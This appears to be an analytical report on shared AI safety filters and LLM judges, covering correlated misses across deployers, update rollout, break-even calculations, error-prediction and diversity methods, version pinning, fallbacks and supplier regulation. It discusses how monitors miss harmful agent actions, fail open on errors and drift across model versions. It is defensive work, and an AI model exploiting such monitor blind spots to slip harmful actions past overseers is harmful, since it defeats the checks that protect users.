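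It is harder to judge how well their makers maintain them. Meta has mainly improved Llama Guard by publishing new models, which deployers then have to test and install. Wu and colleagues list Meta guards from 2023, 2024 and 2025 but none from 2026, and Llama Guard 4 is also the newest Meta guard in Lenin and colleagues' comparison. This doesn't prove that Meta has stopped maintaining the family, but anyone running Llama Guard 3 today would be unwise to count on a fix.

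Hosting removes the wait for customers to adopt an update, but only once the host has one to install. OpenAI's moderation service was still using a 2024 snapshot in June 2026. Cloudflare's customers would all get a new model as soon as Cloudflare switched, but Cloudflare depends on weights that another company publishes. Fixes can also take a long time. About a year passed between Anthropic's two papers, though the company may have made smaller repairs in between.

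Fast adoption spreads bad updates as quickly as good ones, sometimes without notice, as Perspective's users discovered. The failed HaloGuard correction shows how a host might overlook a bad update. If a host had released that version and recall had fallen from 80% to 63%, 1,700 more of every 10,000 harmful messages would have got through. False alarms would have halved, and so would complaints, so the host could easily have mistaken the update for a success.

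Slow adoption offers some protection against bad updates. With the same 90-day pattern, a bad release that its maker withdraws after a week would reach only about 5 of the 100 deployers, while a hosted one would reach them all. But the hosted deployers would lose only 700 deployer-days of proper protection (100 deployers for 7 days), while a good repair that arrives 130 days sooner gives them 13,000 more. Instant adoption is therefore better unless bad updates are much more common than good ones, do much more damage per day, or go unnoticed for months.

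### When joint failure outweighs better accuracy

A break-even calculation can weigh a shared filter's lower miss rate against the danger of all deployers failing together. Suppose a harmful message reaches 100 deployers, and a shared filter misses 0.5% of such messages while independent filters miss 2% each. When all 100 deployers fail at once, the harm equals 100 single misses plus an extra harm H, measured in single misses. If H is 50, the joint failure does as much damage as 150 separate misses.

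The expected loss per message is:

- shared filter: 0.005 × (100 + H) = 0.5 + 0.005H
- independent filters: 100 × 0.02 = 2

The independent filters almost never all fail together, so H doesn't affect their total. The shared filter is worse only if H exceeds 300, which means a joint failure would have to do at least four times the damage of 100 separate misses.

Separate filters also fail together sometimes. Let p be the shared filter's miss rate, q the miss rate of each separate filter, N the number of deployers, and J the chance that all the separate filters miss the same message. As long as J is smaller than p, the break-even value is

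H = N(q − p) / (p − J)

The table keeps the shared filter at 0.5% and varies the other two rates.

| Miss rate of each separate filter | J = 0 | J = 0.2% | J = 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 300 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 100 | 167 | 500 |
| 0.6% | 20 | 33 | 100 |

Correlation among the separate filters strengthens the case for sharing, because keeping them separate then gives less protection. If J reaches 0.5%, the better shared filter is preferable however large H is. J could conceivably be that high, because in Yang's test the share of harmful actions that got past all four judges was almost a third of Opus's miss rate, and the same proportion of a 2% miss rate would be about 0.6%. A hundred different filters would probably all fail together less often than four would, but the extra harm might begin when only half of them fail, which is more likely than all of them failing.

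The case for sharing a filter is weaker when separate filters are nearly as good. If each separate filter has a 0.6% miss rate and their errors are independent, sharing is worse if a joint failure does over 20% more damage than 100 separate misses.

The miss rates in this example are optimistic. PolyGuard 8B, the best model on prompts in Wu and colleagues' test, missed 9.6% of the unsafe ones. But when the separate filters are independent, the break-even is N(q/p − 1), which for a given N depends only on the ratio of the miss rates. A shared filter that misses 10% and separate ones that miss 40% also give a break-even of 300.

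That ratio is hard to estimate. On Young's public prompts, Qwen3Guard missed about 9% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 3 8B missed about 78%. If Qwen3Guard were the shared filter and each separate filter were as weak as Llama Guard 3, the break-even value of H would be about 770. On the new prompts, the two models missed about 70% and 81%, which lowers the break-even value to about 16. A deployer who relied on public benchmarks could greatly overestimate the benefit of the better filter.

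Miss rates also change after deployment. If pooled reports and quick repairs halved the shared filter's average miss rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, the first break-even would rise from 300 to 700. If the filter's popularity attracted enough attackers to double the rate to 1%, the break-even would fall to 100.

When a single failure is enough to cause harm, as with giving someone instructions for a chemical weapon, the shared filter is much safer. A given message has a 0.5% chance of getting through somewhere with the shared filter, compared with 87% with the 100 independent filters. Constitutional Classifiers target this kind of harm, so they are among the strongest cases for concentrating effort.

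H could be very large for an attack that spreads between companies' agents. If every deployer fails, there may be no unaffected system to switch to, and the total damage could be far more than four times that of 100 isolated misses.

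## Ways to limit joint failure and how far they have been tested

A deployer can keep a good shared filter and still reduce the harm when it fails. The deployer can add a filter that works differently, try to predict which verdicts are wrong, use filters trained to make different mistakes, or prepare to replace the filter quickly. Researchers have tested the first two methods in experiments. The support for training filters to make different mistakes is so far mathematical, and the support for quick replacement comes mostly from product documentation.

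### Adding a different kind of filter

An added filter reduces misses only if it catches things the existing one lets through. In Yang's test, fixed rules and a language-model judge shared far fewer misses than two such judges did, probably because rules match text while judges interpret meaning.

Yang also measured what a new gate adds to three judges already in place, testing all four possible trios and counting a harmful action once for each trio that missed it. The rules caught 86 of these misses, while the remaining judge caught 22. Even a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, caught nine. A gate's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what it adds, and Yang recommends choosing gates that work in different ways and then measuring them together.

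Limits on an agent's permissions should be harder to get around than rules that match text. If a database refuses all deletions from the agent's account, the wording of the command doesn't matter. Yang didn't test such limits.

The main drawback of stacking filters is false alarms, since any filter in the stack can raise one. Alotaibi and Ahmed saw their full stack refuse most harmless prompts. A deployer can raise the filters' thresholds, which brings back some of the misses, or send cases where the filters disagree to a person, which takes staff time. Rules that run on the deployer's own machines, however, keep working when a hosted filter is down, and a bad update to the hosted filter doesn't change them.

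### Predicting when a filter is wrong

Faulkner and colleagues developed CorrectGuard for deployers whose staff can't read the messages. It uses a separate "correctness model" that receives a text and the filter's verdict, and estimates the probability that the verdict is right. This model doesn't need access to the filter's scores or weights.

The researchers tested it on three open guard models: IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They ran each guard on 13 public datasets and recorded which verdicts were wrong. They then prepared a correctness model on 12 of the datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this until each dataset had been left out once.

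The table shows how often the correctness model was right about the guard's verdicts, averaged over the unseen datasets. The baseline for any gain is the guard's own accuracy, because a model that always predicted the guard was right would get that score.

| Guard model | Guard's own accuracy | GPT-5.4 shown ten examples (best version) | Fine-tuned Phi-4 | Small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
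| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 83% | 76% | 70% |

The largest gain was about 25 percentage points, for the weakest guard. Results varied a good deal between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, the version with the best average improved on only 6 of the 13 datasets. For Granite Guardian, two of the GPT-5.4 versions improved on all but two of the datasets. One of the exceptions was OpenOrca, a set of ordinary harmless requests that may be the closest of the 13 to a typical deployer's traffic.

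A filter has only two possible verdicts, so predicting that one is wrong amounts to giving the other. This makes CorrectGuard in effect a second filter that also sees the first one's verdict. Some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better judge than a small guard model, and Faulkner and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5.4 would do without seeing the guard's verdict. If CorrectGuard works as a second language-model judge, it could share many of the guard's misses, as Yang's judges did with each other.

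Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the predictions to sort verdicts, not to replace them. A deployer would accept the verdicts that the correctness model rates most likely to be right and send the others to a stronger filter. To keep errors to 10% of accepted verdicts, a deployer using the best sorting for each guard could accept only 24% to 36% of verdicts. That share would probably be higher on ordinary traffic, because these guards were wrong on about a third or more of the test items.

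The predicted probabilities were unreliable. Even in the best case, the correctness model's average confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A deployer therefore can't add up the predictions to estimate how often its filter fails on live traffic.

CorrectGuard targets both misses and false alarms, and needs at least one extra model call per item. Stricter privacy rules may also prevent sharing the text with other models. For that case, the researchers tried "fingerprints", which reduce a text to 3,072 ones and zeros with random noise added. With fingerprints, accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +3.1 points. All the tests used public datasets and open guards in place of commercial ones, so it is unclear how well the method works on a hosted service's real traffic.

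### Training filters to make different mistakes

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate classifiers that are rarely all wrong about the same item. Their answer depends on why a classifier gets an item wrong. (Kleinberg also co-authored the 2021 hiring result.)

A classifier may miss a harmful message because of bad luck in its training data. Suppose a message has a 10% chance of fooling a classifier trained on a random sample. Three classifiers trained on independent samples would all miss it 0.1% of the time. This requires either three times as much data or splitting the existing data three ways, which would probably make each classifier less accurate.

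Another reason is chance in the training process, such as the random starting weights of a neural network. In that case, training again on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learning methods that are pointwise replicable, which means that if the developer fixes the random choices and trains on two different samples, the two classifiers agree about any given item with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. (Here ρ measures instability, not the error correlation.) A failure therefore comes mostly from unlucky random choices, and training again with new ones can avoid it.

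Let q be the chance that one trained classifier gets the item wrong, and assume it is below 50%. The chance that k classifiers trained on the same sample all get it wrong is then at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

This limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible training samples. With q = 10% and ρ = 1%, the limit for k classifiers is 0.3^k, which is 9% for two, 2.7% for three and 0.24% for five, and it holds for at least 90% of samples. The guarantee is much weaker than independence, under which two classifiers would both fail only 1% of the time. It also needs a lot of data, because the required sample size grows roughly with 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues say that training on separate samples is usually better unless the developer needs replicability anyway.

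Retraining can't make up for missing data. Suppose one message in 1,000 is in a particular dialect. A random sample of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of including none in that dialect, and every classifier trained on that sample may then fail on the dialect. With 5,000 messages, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no learning method can avoid this need for more data.

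Filters trained on separate samples also miss some of the same messages, because some messages are harder to classify than others. In the earlier example based on Eckhardt and Lee's model, two filters trained on entirely separate data would both miss 3.6% of messages.

Sharing a base model makes filters even more likely to miss the same messages. Suppose half of the available base models lead to filters with a 10% chance of missing a certain message, and the other half to filters with a 90% chance. Two filters built on the same randomly chosen base both miss the message 41% of the time. If the developer randomly chooses each filter's base separately, that falls to 25%.

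The proofs assume that training examples and future messages come from the same population, which fails when an attacker searches for unusual wording. They also assume that each message has a fixed correct label, which is doubtful when people disagree over what counts as harmful. Cohen and colleagues ran no experiments.

One suggestion is that future training methods could directly penalise shared errors. An older technique, negative correlation learning, similarly rewards a group of models for disagreeing. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) says earlier research found that training all the models together can easily produce poor ones. Its own experiments, which weren't about safety filters, therefore trained them one at a time. Disagreement isn't valuable in itself, since a filter that raises false alarms at random disagrees with the others without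 catching much that they miss.

Competing companies would have to coordinate to divide up training data, but one host could do this alone. It could train three filters on separate data and assign each to a third of its customers. Customers with different filters would then be less likely to share a blind spot, although an outage at the host could still affect all of them.

### Pinned versions and staged releases

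Deployers can guard against a bad update by pinning a version, which keeps the filter unchanged until they switch. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists a dated snapshot from September 2024 and a "latest" name that can move to a new model. Because only one snapshot is listed, pinning probably makes no difference today, but it would when OpenAI next upgrades the model. Pinning also delays fixes until the deployer changes versions.

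OpenAI now advises that thresholds may need recalibrating after a model upgrade, which is safer than its earlier advice. When it launched the current model, it said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* that thresholds should carry over to later models because scores were now calibrated, meaning that about 40% of items scoring 0.4 should violate the policy. But two calibrated models can give the same message different scores, so a threshold may represent the same probability of a violation and still let different messages through.

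Before relying on a pinned version, a deployer also needs to know whether it freezes the underlying classifier or only the deployer's own settings. In *Deploy your guardrail*, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) describes a version as a snapshot of the customer's guardrail and offers a test window for comparing versions.

Yang's records show why it helps to log which model answers. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the model name returned with each answer. When Yang later pinned the versions, the service returned the requested model every time. The results still varied when other conditions changed. Opus 4.8 missed 72 harmful actions in the pinned test and 48 in an earlier collection that listed the same version. A deployer that uses a language model as a judge should therefore keep its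 instructions and batch size fixed, as well as its version.

In a staged release, the host applies an update to a small share of its traffic before releasing it to everyone. This reveals false alarms much more readily than misses. Suppose 10,000 messages a day go to the new version, and one in 1,000 is harmful. If the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 2%, the host sees about 100 extra blocks on the first day. If the catch rate for harmful messages falls from 80% to 63%, the host catches about 6 instead of 8, a change nobody would notice. Hosts therefore need to test updates on a prepared set of harmful messages as well. On a set of 1,000, the same decline would be obvious, because catches would fall from 800 to 630.

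### A fallback that works

A second filter that takes over during an outage can greatly reduce the time an application spends unfiltered or stopped. If both filters are available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, they are both down for about 32 seconds a year, compared with almost nine hours for one alone. If a tenth of the main filter's downtime comes from a cloud fault that also disables the fallback, both are down for about 53 minutes a year, so the fallback should run on separate infrastructure.

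Mozilla.ai's software package any-guardrail makes it easier to switch filters by giving them all the same interface. According to *Introducing any-guardrail*, a developer can switch by changing a name in the code and supplying any other settings the new filter requires. The package started with open models, but Mozilla.ai's documentation page *openai moderation* shows that it now also supports OpenAI's service, with either the dated snapshot or the latest version.

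The new filter may behave differently from the old one even if switching only requires changing a name. Mozilla.ai acknowledges that a filter's hazard categories may not match what a deployer needs. A deployer preparing for a closure should run the replacement on some of its own traffic, without letting it block anything, and use the results to set thresholds. The common interface is also a shared component, so a bug in it could affect people who use different filters.

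A backup classifier may also lack the capacity to take over. OpenAI's free tier allows 250 moderation requests a minute but only 10,000 tokens, which is enough for about 50 messages of 200 tokens each. A busy application that switched to it during an outage could exceed the token limit almost immediately.

Deployers should test the switch by causing a failure on purpose. When OpenAI returns moderation results alongside a model's answer, the results can contain an error instead of scores, even though the model still generates its answer. Software that checks only for a "flagged" result might treat the error as a pass and fail open, even if nobody chose that setting.

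### Reporting failures to other deployers

If deployers shared reports of attacks that their classifiers missed, a bypass could be stopped sooner elsewhere. But the message that got through may contain a customer's private data, and publishing a working bypass also helps attackers. The CorrectGuard tests used fingerprints from BinaryShield, a method for sharing threat information between AI services. One deployer could circulate the fingerprint of a confirmed attack, and others could search their own traffic for similar fingerprints. The weak CorrectGuard results don't rule this out, because matching a known attack may be easier than predicting an unknown error.

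### Rules on critical suppliers

Financial regulators already have rules about depending on a few technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to consider the risk of relying too heavily on one supplier, and to plan how to leave any that supports a critical or important function. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the financial regulators then set requirements for its services.

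Both regimes could cover some moderation services, though neither was written for them. The EU law defines technology services broadly, so a hosted filter that a bank uses would probably count as one. The duty to plan an exit would more likely apply to a gate that checks an agent's payments than to a filter on a general help chatbot. A guard model that the bank downloads and runs itself may fall outside the supplier rules, because nobody is providing an ongoing service. Supervisors seem unlikely to designate a company for moderation alone, but a cloud company designated for its other services might also host a filter.

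Most deployers aren't financial firms, so these rules don't protect them directly. The rules deal mainly with outages, security and plans for leaving a supplier, and neither regime sets a maximum miss rate. A filter could therefore meet every continuity requirement and still miss the same harmful content at every bank that uses it.

### A chatbot and an agent that can delete data

In a hypothetical example, a small company runs a general chatbot, and another company runs agents that can delete customers' data. Each screens 10,000 items a day, of which 10 are harmful. Each company's filter misses 10% of harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In the test by Wu and colleagues, PolyGuard 8B missed 9.6% and wrongly flagged 9.1%. The example uses a lower rate of wrong flags because ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify.

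Both companies are considering a second filter of a different kind with the same error rates as the first. This example assumes the two filters' errors are independent. For the chatbot, a miss costs $20 on average, because the model may refuse anyway, and a false alarm costs $0.50 in lost goodwill. For the agents, a miss costs $5,000 in lost data and repairs, and a false alarm costs $2 for a person to review the action. All four costs are invented.

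| Per day | One filter | Two different filters |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1 | 0.1 |
| False alarms | 200 | 396 |
| Cost to the chatbot company | $120 | $200 |
| Cost to the agent operator | $5,400 | about $1,290 |

The second filter prevents 0.9 misses a day and adds 196 false alarms. Ignoring the cost of running it, the filter is worth having if a miss is more than about 218 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is 40 times as bad for the chatbot company and 2,500 times as bad for the agent operator, so the filter is worth having only for the operator. If the chatbot served people at risk of suicide, a miss could be far worse, and the filter could be worth having there too.

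The chatbot company would do better to choose one well-maintained filter and put its remaining effort into being ready to replace it. It could pin the filter's version, test each update on a few hundred labelled messages, and keep a small guard model ready on its own server. OpenAI's free tier wouldn't be enough as a backup, since it allows only 5,000 moderation requests a day.

The agent operator should use rules alongside its judge, have a person review flagged actions, and block actions when the judge doesn't respond. If it instead added a second judge, and the two judges' misses had the 0.43 correlation that Yang found, it would still have almost 0.5 misses a day, at a total cost of about $3,200. Yang's rules missed about half of the harmful actions in areas they didn't target, but even rules that weak would save the operator about $2,100 a day.

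Neither company's calculation includes the extra harm from many deployers failing together (H in the break-even calculation), because most of that harm falls on others. The agent operator can also cut the cost of each miss, perhaps to $400, by keeping backups that the agents can't delete and regularly practising restoring them. The second filter would then cost more than it saves.
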